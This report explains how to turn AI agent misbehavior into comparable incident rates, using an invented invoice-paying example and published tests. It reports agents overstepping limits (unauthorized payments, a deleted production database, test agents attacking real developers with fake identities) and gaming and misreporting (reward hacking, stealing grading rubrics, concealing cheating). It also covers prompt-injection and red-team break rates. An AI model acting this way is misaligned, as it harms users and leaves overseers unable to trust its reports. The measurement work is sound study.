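# Measuring AI agent misbehavior as incident rates that buyers can compare

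## What a misbehavior rate is and why buyers want one

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system, over many steps. Sometimes an agent, by mistake or knowingly, takes an unauthorized action, meaning one that its user or the company's rules did not allow. A misbehavior rate, or incident rate, is the number of these events divided by the number of opportunities for them. Older industries already use similar rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Companies that buy AI agents would like a similar number for the products they are considering.

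Suppose a finance department pays 50,000 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to do the job. Vendor A's agent makes 2 unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices, and vendor B's makes 5. At this volume, A's agent would make about 10 unauthorized payments a month and B's about 25. The department, both vendors and all figures about them, here and below, are invented.

A short trial would probably not reveal the difference. Over 500 invoices, A's agent has a 90% chance of making no unauthorized payments and B's has a 78% chance, so the department would most likely see none from either agent. Economists call a product like this a credence good because the buyer cannot readily judge its quality, even after using it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models and treats published scores as the substitute buyers rely on. Vendors may also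 lose sales because of buyers' doubts. Cyera, a security company that appears in The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal*, says a lack of trust has "stalled" AI adoption recently, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells protection against unauthorized tool use.

### One model, several deployments

Each vendor sells a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A's scaffold might look up the supplier's bank details in the company's records before each payment, while B's takes the account number straight from the invoice. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from instruction to finish. In this example, a run covers one invoice, from arrival to payment or refusal. A deployment is one model in one scaffold, with given permissions, doing a given mix of tasks for a given user or company.

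A and B could have built on the same model. The gap between 2 and 5 would then come from differences in the scaffolds, the permissions and the invoices each vendor used for its measurement. A buyer could not distinguish the two products by reading the model's system card, the document in which its developer reports test results and safeguards at release.

The department can create further deployments without changing vendor. It can have the agent draft payments for a clerk to approve, raise the agent's spending limit, or have it process the invoices of a newly acquired subsidiary whose supplier records are disorganized. The clerk's review matters a good deal. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of their reliability research, separates agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. It holds the second group to a much higher standard because nobody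 reviews their output before it takes effect.

### Events over exposure

An incident rate is a fraction, r = k / n. The numerator k is the number of events that fit a definition written down beforehand. The denominator n is the number of exposure units, which are occasions on which the event could have happened. These can be runs, actions, conversation turns or, in this case, invoices. Ten unauthorized payments in 50,000 invoices give r = 0.0002, or 2 per 10,000. Multiplying r by the number of invoices expected next month gives the expected number of unauthorized payments.

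A misbehavior rate is useful to a buyer if it is stable over time, comparable across vendors and valid for the buyer's own use, and if the buyer can convert it into money or use it to make a decision.

Stability means that the underlying rate stays the same even though the monthly count varies. For A's agent, 7 unauthorized payments one month and 13 the next would be unremarkable. Putting a new model in the scaffold creates a new deployment, so the old rate no longer describes the product A sells.

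Differences in what counts as misbehavior can easily make two rates incomparable. Suppose A counts only payments to a wrong account, while B also counts duplicate payments and payments above the approval limit. B's rate of 5 might then reflect better conduct than A's rate of 2.

A rate can be comparable with other vendors' rates and still be wrong for a buyer whose mix of work differs from the one tested. Say A's agent makes 1 unauthorized payment per 10,000 invoices from known suppliers and 21 per 10,000 from new ones. A measured it where new suppliers send 5% of invoices, so its rate was 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21 = 2 per 10,000. If new suppliers send 30% of this department's invoices, the same agent's rate there is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 21 = 7 per 10,000. If B's agent makes 5 per 10,000 with either kind of supplier, it is the safer purchase for this department.

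The test conditions matter as much as the mix. A base rate is how often an event occurs in ordinary use, without anyone trying to provoke it, but most tests try to provoke it. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted messages in which someone with no authority over the task asked the agent to change it, for example by redirecting a payment. Across 16 models, in worlds that also held other hazards, agents obeyed in 46.2% of the runs in which they read the message. The same agent could have both this rate and a rate of 2 in 10,000 if only about one invoice in 2,000 came with such a message.

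Once the other conditions hold, a buyer can easily convert the rates into money. If an unauthorized payment costs the department $300 on average to find and recover, these payments cost it $3,000 a month with A's agent and $7,500 with B's. B then has to be at least $4,500 a month cheaper to compete. The department might also use the rate to make decisions that don't involve price, such as whether a clerk must approve every payment to a new account.

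### Scores, lists and indexes

Buyers seldom receive a number like this. They usually get a task success score, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly. Suppose A's agent handles 98% of invoices correctly and B's handles 99%. A's 1,000 monthly failures consist of 990 invoices returned to a clerk and 10 unauthorized payments. B's 500 consist of 475 returned invoices and 25 unauthorized payments. A department that chooses by success score picks B and gets two and a half times as many unauthorized payments, the failures it most wanted to avoid.

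Rabanser and colleagues make this argument in general form. Average accuracy treats a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure. Their real cases include a coding assistant from the company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made an unauthorized purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they score safety as

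safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation),

where a violation is a breach of a rule set in advance, and severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high. (In their own tests recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach.) They leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would bury an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

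Even the safety formula can give the same score to violations that differ in severity. Four low-severity violations per 10,000 runs and one high-severity violation per 10,000 both come to 0.9999. A finance department would care about the difference between four trivial errors and one large transfer to a stranger, so it needs the frequency and the severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues also report them separately.

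Success scores also miss misbehavior on the way to a correct result. Lia and Dipta therefore graded every run twice, once for whether the task succeeded and once for seven kinds of failure, so a run could complete its task and still be flagged. Among runs with no planted hazard, 1.5% had an irreversible effect outside the task's scope.

A list of incidents has the opposite defect, because it counts misbehavior but has no denominator. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents, 63 from all of 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, or about 2.6 times as many per month. The catalog can't show whether the rate of misbehavior rose or fell, because that depends on how much more companies used agents. If they ran agents five times as often in 2026, the rate fell by nearly half, but if they ran them twice as often, it rose.

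The numerator is unreliable too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), another such collection, includes only what people disclose, and its largest group of records comes from a single research site. Vendors with mature disclosure programs appear more often, so if vendor A publishes its failures and vendor B does not, A will have the longer list. A malware campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, the same as a mishap with one victim. The registry's paper therefore rules out reading its counts as estimates of incidence or vendor risk. Buyers can still use such lists to learn what can go wrong. In the catalog of 199, researchers mostly demonstrated prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in text that the agent reads), but harm in practice came mostly from agents' own decisions. A buyer who asks only about attacks would miss most of that harm.

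Composite scores blend several signals into one index. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage and concludes that usage is rising substantially faster. This is mildly good news, and it is compatible with the growing catalog above. But the incident index adds together actual harms, misuse that companies thwarted and allegations in lawsuits, and the usage index adds together users, computation and spending. The paper calls its conclusion directional and the incident index very noisy. A buyer can't multiply such an index by 50,000 invoices to estimate how many incidents to expect.

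### Whether a rate can belong to a model

Public rates that compare vendors exist, but people disagree about what they can be used for. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent passes the check on a task while violating the task's intent. For each of 20 models, the tracker publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

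The hope is that buyers will use the tracker to push developers to compete on safety as well as capability, in what Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter calls a "race to the top". Most public safety data comes from developers' own tests, so an outsider who runs the same scenarios on every model gives buyers a common measure. Approximate rates are enough, because when one model cheats nearly eighty times as often as another on the same scenarios, buyers have good reason to press the worse model's vendor for an explanation.

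Buyers need to know which event a misbehavior rate counts. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) emphasized the poor results of open models, whose weights anyone can download. That fits the tracker's results on prompt injection, but the two worst models on cheating were both closed.

Published scores also become targets for developers. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI developers, buyers, regulators and investors, in which developers learn what raises their scores and invest in it. In the simulation, keeping test questions private, as Gray Swan does, narrowed the gap between scores and buyers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers set the simulated buyers' needs by hand and offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is a reason to watch for gaming but doesn't measure how much gaming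 occurs.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that a safety question has no meaning until someone specifies the context. Their example is a phishing email, which reads like any other email because the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never sees. Similarly, whether an invoice requesting payment to a new account is fraudulent depends on facts in the company's records, and the company's rules determine whether the payment is authorized. However, the essay is mainly about misuse by people, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, which are closer to what a buyer of agents worries about. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model and that blanket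 statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, but it concerns where to fix problems, while buyers need to know where to measure them.

Traditional safety engineering supports the critics on measurement. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, while work on the most advanced AI models typically does not consider any specific application. Developers partly agree. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built. After deliberately searching for failures in several models, Anthropic also cautioned on its Alignment Science Blog that rates might differ partly because it had not found the setup most likely to make each model fail. Rabanser and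 colleagues, who tested each benchmark with a single scaffold, acknowledge that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results.

A change of setting matters less if it affects all agents alike. If every agent's rate doubles between the public test and the department's own invoices, the published rates are too low but still rank the agents correctly, so the department can use them to draw up a shortlist. Lia and Dipta found that rankings can change, however. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth of 16 models on ordinary tasks and first once hazards were present, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from a tie for third to eighth. These rankings measure task success under hazards that the researchers designed, and the researchers decline to treat them as a safety rating of any model. But if misbehavior rates also change order, as they did when new suppliers took A's agent from 2 to 7 and left B's at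 5, a public table can lead the department to choose the wrong vendor.

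## Choosing the event to count and the unit to divide by

Before the finance department can compare A's rate with B's, both vendors have to count the same event. Two clerks going through the same payment log would soon disagree about which entries are "unauthorized payments" unless they had a definition that led them to the same total. For the invoice agent, an unauthorized payment could be defined as a payment order that the agent submits to the bank and that, under the department's written rules and supplier records at that moment, has at least one of four faults.

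1. Wrong payee: the account is not the one on file for the supplier.
2. Wrong amount: the order differs from what the department owes on the invoice. Paying an invoice twice falls here, because after the first payment the department owes nothing.
3. Missing approval: the rules required a person to approve the payment, and nobody did.
4. Limit exceeded: the invoice total is more than the agent may pay on its own.

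Each order counts once, however many faults it has. Otherwise a single transfer that went to a stranger's account, lacked approval and exceeded the limit would add three incidents to a vendor's total. The limit applies to the invoice total because an agent with a $20,000 limit might pay a $30,000 invoice in two payments of $15,000, each under the limit.

### Hard cases

A clerk tells an AI agent to "settle up with Hartley before Friday." Hartley, a supplier, has one overdue invoice and three that fall due next month, and the agent pays all four. If no written rule forbids early payment, none of the payments counts as an incident. But if the rules require the agent to ask whenever an instruction has two readings, the agent skipped a required approval and the three early payments count. A vendor with a stricter rulebook will record more incidents for the same conduct, so a fair comparison of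 two vendors' agents needs one rulebook for both.

Testers of AI models face the same problem. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An invoice agent could make a similar error with two suppliers with nearly identical names.

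An unauthorized payment that the bank's fraud filter blocks still counts under the definition above, because the agent submitted the order. If a vendor counts only completed payments, its figure depends on the bank's filter as well as the agent. Suppose A's 10 unauthorized payments a month are the ones that went through, and the bank blocked another 15. A's agent submitted 25 in total. If B's figure of 25 already includes blocked orders, the two agents are equally error-prone.

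If an agent pays the wrong account but notices and gets the money back within a minute, the payment also counts, although the quick recovery makes it less severe. Whether a bad action ends well can be a matter of luck. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the systems it had entered as real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

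The last case is a forged invoice, sent in a real supplier's name with a new account number. If the agent pays it, the payment counts because the account doesn't match the one on file, even though someone deceived the agent. If the fraudster had earlier talked a clerk into changing the account on file, the payment doesn't count, because the agent correctly followed the records. The department loses just as much, but it should log that loss as fraud and leave it out of the agent's rate.

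### Attempts, harm and intent

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had to distinguish attempted harm from actual harm. It was testing agents' hacking ability by asking them to find protected data in a simulated network. Some agents left the network and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code, which the maintainer refused to do.

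UK AISI cataloged 19 unsanctioned actions and found no resulting real-world harm, so a count of harms would be zero and a poor measure of the agents' behavior. UK AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a person's vigilance. A company with less watchful staff could get a worse result from the same agent.

Attempts also come in stages. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up study, tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking scenarios. It tracked how far each model went toward attacking an outsider through five stages, from investigating a target to trying to deliver malicious code. Mythos 5 reached the final stage in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached it in 1% or less, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5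 never did.

Counting from the first stage would give very different results, because all eight models frequently investigated an outsider, which in itself affects nobody. GPT-5.5 sometimes built and tested attacks that it never delivered. The reasons it wrote down for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. So GPT-5.5's zero might not last in a setting with fewer obstacles. For invoices, submission to the bank is a sensible threshold because it is the agent's own last step. The department could keep a separate count of near misses, such as a payment to a wrong account that failed only because the bank's website was down.

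Buyers also want to know whether the agent made a mistake or knew it was overstepping, since the remedies differ. A better supplier lookup prevents many mistakes, but an agent that has read the rule and pays anyway needs tighter permissions.

It is hard to establish what an agent knew, however. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After more experiments, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. The agent in the UK incident reasoned similarly. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting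 the software project, was "genuinely real", but the agent apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Counting overreach as "knowing" only when a run contains such reasoning would therefore leave out 43% to 89% of attacking runs.

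It is easier to label an agent by what information it had and what it did than by what it believed. The agent was informed if the correct account number appears in the run's log before the payment, and uninformed if it doesn't. It was evasive if it split a payment to get under a limit or reported a false account number to the clerk.

A severity scale can then combine conduct and consequences. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, covers conduct. METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and for deception, using four tiers for each based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased logs.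 METR selected these cases, so the proportions are not incident rates.

For consequences, the finance department could use four grades:

- Grade 1: the bank or a clerk stopped the payment.
- Grade 2: the money left and came back in full within a day.
- Grade 3: the money came back later, or only in part.
- Grade 4: none of it came back.

The payment that the agent recalled within a minute is grade 2. An evasive payment that the bank stopped is grade 1, but it might worry the department more than an uninformed payment at grade 3.

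### What to divide by

With the event fixed, A still has 10 unauthorized payments a month and B has 25, but their rates depend on the exposure unit. Suppose A's agent sends orders straight to the payment system and takes 8 actions and 3 minutes per invoice, while B's agent clicks through the bank's website and takes 40 actions and 6 minutes. The average invoice is $2,000. A's unauthorized payments average $20,000, because its errors fall on large invoices, and B's average $1,000.

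| Exposure unit | Vendor A | Vendor B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 10 in 50,000, or 2 per 10,000 | 25 in 50,000, or 5 per 10,000 | A |
| Actions | 10 in 400,000, or 2.5 per 100,000 | 25 in 2,000,000, or 1.25 per 100,000 | B |
| Hours worked | 10 in 2,500, or 4 per 1,000 | 25 in 5,000, or 5 per 1,000 | A |
| Money moved | $200,000 in $100 million, or $2 per $1,000 | $25,000 in $100 million, or $0.25 per $1,000 | B |

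B's agent makes two and a half times as many unauthorized payments as A's in the same month, but it also takes five times as many actions, so it looks twice as safe when measured per action. A vendor could halve its rate per action by having the agent take twice as many actions, even if the extra ones prevented no unauthorized payments. Hourly rates have a similar weakness, since faster computers would raise them even if the agent's behavior had not changed. The department needs a denominator that the vendor's design doesn't affect, such as the number of invoices.

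The rate based on money moved measures how much money is at risk. B does better on this measure, which should matter to a department with a few very large suppliers. But one mistaken transfer of $500,000 would more than triple A's figure for the month, so this rate will vary far more than the rate per invoice.

Runs are a good unit as long as each run covers one invoice. If A's agent handled invoices in batches of 100, it would complete 500 runs a month, and 10 unauthorized payments in 10 different batches would give a rate of 2% of runs. B, at one invoice per run, would report 0.05%. Rates per payment and per invoice differ when an agent refuses a lot of work. An agent that returns half of its 50,000 invoices to a clerk and makes 10 unauthorized payments among the rest has a rate of 2 per 10,000 invoices but 4 per 10,000 payments. The rate per payment is the better guide if the department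 later wants the agent to pay every invoice.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows why the denominator should leave out occasions with no real exposure. The search found four incidents comprising seven runs, because four runs in one incident attacked the same target. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking evaluation. It found three of the incidents, or six runs, a rate of about 4 per 100,000. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found all four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of 1.5 runs per 100 million. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, mostly because Anthropic had added transcripts in which a break-in was hardly possible. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

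### The UK incident as a rate

UK AISI ran its hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and nine of the 10 involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
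| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 0.16 |

The overall result can be reported as 8.2% of runs or as 0.16 actions per run. An agent that oversteps once often does so again in the same run, so 0.16 does not mean that 16% of runs went wrong. UK AISI cautions that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity and were not separate incidents, and it declared a single security incident.

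The 8.2% rate is an average across seven models that depends on how often UK AISI ran each one, and no individual model had that rate. If UK AISI had run all seven equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the average would have been about 3.4%.

None of these figures is a base rate for customers. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behavior in released products. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left its account details in public for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behavior is outside testing. Anthropic had similar incidents and considers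 the behavior in them unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but as the vendor it has an interest in that conclusion.

Experts read these incidents differently. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, emphasized that agents repeatedly chose unauthorized routes when those looked useful. UK AISI's findings partly support Hobbhahn, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. Mitchell's point still means that the 8.2% can't be applied to invoice work, since a finance department doesn't ask its agent to break into anything. Buyers have a reason to test for overreach, but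 they can't use the incident to estimate how much to expect.

Rates vary widely even among hacking tests. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In UK AISI's follow-up, Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 had the highest rate both times, but the other two fell from about 30% to 1% or less when the scenarios and the event being counted changed. Some models also recognize that they are being tested, which makes their rates harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its follow-up runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do on a real network.

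### Rates that apply only under attack

Some published rates cover only deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Gray Swan holds public contests for red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. In its contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, they made about 5.7 million attempts, each a single user message. They broke a model's safeguards in 157,308 of these attempts (2.8%). The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

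The contest's result also depends on the exposure unit. The rate was 2.8% per message but 26% per person, because 1,179 of the 4,508 red teamers achieved at least one break. Participants sent well over a thousand messages each on average. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, an attacker who sent 25 would have a 51% chance of at least one break. The same calculation gives 7% for the most resistant model and 95% for the least resistant. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some never find a method that works, but a buyer who expects persistent attackers can still face a high risk when the rate per message is low.

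To turn such a rate into incidents, the buyer must multiply it by how often attacks arrive:

expected incidents from attacks = invoices × share of invoices carrying an attack × chance that an attack succeeds.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the department's 50,000 monthly invoices carries an attack, or 50 a month. At a success rate of 11.4%, the department should expect 5.7 incidents a month, and at 0.3% it should expect 0.15, or about one every seven months. A company that received only one attack a month would expect 0.11 incidents a month even with the weaker model, slightly fewer than the department would with the stronger one.

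Which vendor is safer can also depend on how often attacks arrive. Suppose A's and B's rates of 2 and 5 per 10,000 exclude attacks, and that attacks succeed 11.4% of the time against A's agent and 0.3% against B's. With 50,000 invoices and 50 attacks a month, A's agent makes 10 + 5.7 = 15.7 unauthorized payments and B's makes 25 + 0.15 = 25.15. B becomes the safer choice only when attacks exceed about 135 a month, or one invoice in 370.

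The department could not copy the contest's percentages into this formula. Gray Swan's red teamers were competing for prizes and could adjust each message to the model's last reply, whereas a fraudster who sends a forged invoice may get one try and no reply. A break in the contest was also not an unauthorized payment. The department would need to send forged invoices through A's and B's own scaffolds to learn how often they succeed, and check its fraud records to learn how often they arrive. Those records date from when clerks paid the invoices. If fraudsters learn that an agent is easy to fool, they will probably send its users more forgeries.

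## How agent tests produce a rate

The finance department could run a small agent test by sending forged invoices through both vendors' agents and counting how many each agent pays. Organizations that publish misbehavior rates do much the same on a larger scale. They write scenarios, build a place for the agent to work, choose a scaffold, run each scenario several times, label every run and average the results. Their choices at each step affect the final percentage.

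### Writing the scenarios

A scenario is a task with a route to misbehavior that is easier or quicker than the proper one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from Gray Swan's reward-hacking test. The agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Because the agent had freed the space, it would have passed a test that checked only for that.

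The finance department could write four scenarios for its invoices:

- A supplier resends an invoice that the department has already paid.
- An invoice gives a different account number from the one on file.
- An invoice exceeds the agent's limit, but the agent could split the payment.
- A payment due today needs approval, and the approver is on vacation.

In all four, the agent can behave correctly by holding the invoice and telling a clerk. A scenario with no correct way to finish would measure what the agent does when it is stuck. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that the institute's staff had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

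Testers also decide how tempting to make cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses ordinary programming problems and makes cheating easy, for example by letting the agent edit the files that test its program. The shortcuts in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* are closer to those in normal work, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from data stored near the task. Of the 13 models tested on it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, and a DeepSeek model had the highest rate, at 13.9%.

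Other rates come from unintended loopholes. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluators increasingly have to think about these as models get better at solving problems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, describes an extreme case. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode tasks, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are different models from the same developer, and anyone who judged that developer by one of these tests would be badly misled about the result of the other.

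### Building the environment and fixing the scaffold

The environment is everything the agent can read or change during the test. In a test of invoice handling, it would include a copy of the supplier records, an inbox and a simulated bank.

Flaws in the environment can cause misbehavior that the tester didn't intend to measure. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which updates the results of Rabanser and colleagues' project, reports several such flaws in its setup for GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that often require web research. The agent could open a directory that held the correct answers. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers closed all three routes. They also found that the agent had failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing, so those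 failures were not evidence about the model.

Testers who want to compare models usually put them all in the same scaffold, so that differences in the results come from the models. A buyer needs to compare finished products, and a test that removed A's lookup of suppliers' bank details would leave out part of the product. The department should therefore run both agents as the vendors sell them, in the same environment. Changing the scaffold or the prompt can change a model's rate considerably, so any report of a rate should describe both.

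### Repeating and labeling the runs

An agent can behave differently when it attempts the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero where they could. Outcomes still varied, so they ran each task five times.

Repeated runs can also show whether misbehavior is confined to certain tasks. If an agent cheats in every run of one scenario in five and never in the others, its overall rate is 20%, and a company can avoid the cheating by not giving it that kind of task. An agent that cheats in a fifth of the runs of every scenario has the same rate, but the company can't avoid the cheating that way.

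Princeton summarizes how far repeated runs agree with a consistency score:

consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. Under the project's original formula, the same result scored 0, as did any other disagreement between runs. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake, and the researchers corrected the published scores. The same runs can therefore have different scores in the two versions.

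The next step is to label each run, which a program can do when misbehavior leaves a clear trace. To detect unauthorized payments, it can compare the payment order with the supplier records, the approval log and the agent's limit. Cheating on a programming task is harder to recognize, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect. The program may miss cheating if an agent finds a shortcut that nobody planted.

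Testers can also use an automated judge, a model or program that reads the record of a run and labels it as misbehavior or not. Gabor and colleagues compared an AI judge with hidden tests, a check for edited test files and human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. But even a good judge makes errors, which can badly distort a low rate.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to label a run, and reading its written reasoning is not enough either. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorized action in 40% of its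 cases.

### Averaging, and who chooses the average

Testers commonly average twice, first over the runs of each scenario and then over the scenarios:

rate = (k₁/n₁ + k₂/n₂ + … + k_S/n_S) / S,

where S is the number of scenarios, n is the number of runs of a scenario and k is the number of those runs with misbehavior.

Suppose the finance department runs each of its four scenarios ten times with each agent. The last column below shows how often the department receives invoices like those in each scenario in its real work.

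| Scenario | A's unauthorized payments in 10 runs | B's unauthorized payments in 10 runs | Frequency per 10,000 real invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice already paid | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Different account number | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Over the limit | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Approver on vacation | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average over scenarios | 20% | 25% | |

A looks safer, but the ranking would reverse if the department had written three versions of the invoice with a different account number, run each version ten times and got the same result for each. Each agent would then have 60 runs, with 20 unauthorized payments (33%) for A and 12 (20%) for B. If the department averages within each scenario first, the results stay at 20% for A and 25% for B, because the three versions together still count as one scenario.

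However, the department could count the three versions as separate scenarios. The average over six scenarios would then be 33% for A and 20% for B, so B would look safer instead of A. No statistical rule settles whether three similar invoices are one scenario or three, so whoever writes the test decides.

The averages also give every scenario equal weight, although the department receives four times as many duplicate invoices as invoices with a different account number. If neither agent makes unauthorized payments on other invoices, the department can weight the results by the last column. A's rate is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 2 per 10,000 invoices, and B's is 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 5 per 10,000. The test percentages, 20% and 25%, are much higher than these real-work rates of 0.02% and 0.05% because every test invoice contains a temptation. They also understate the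 difference between the vendors, since B makes two and a half times as many unauthorized payments as A in real work but only a quarter more in the test.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The reward-hacking test in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. These are some of Gray Swan and Faisal's December 2026 results for the 20 models.

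| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

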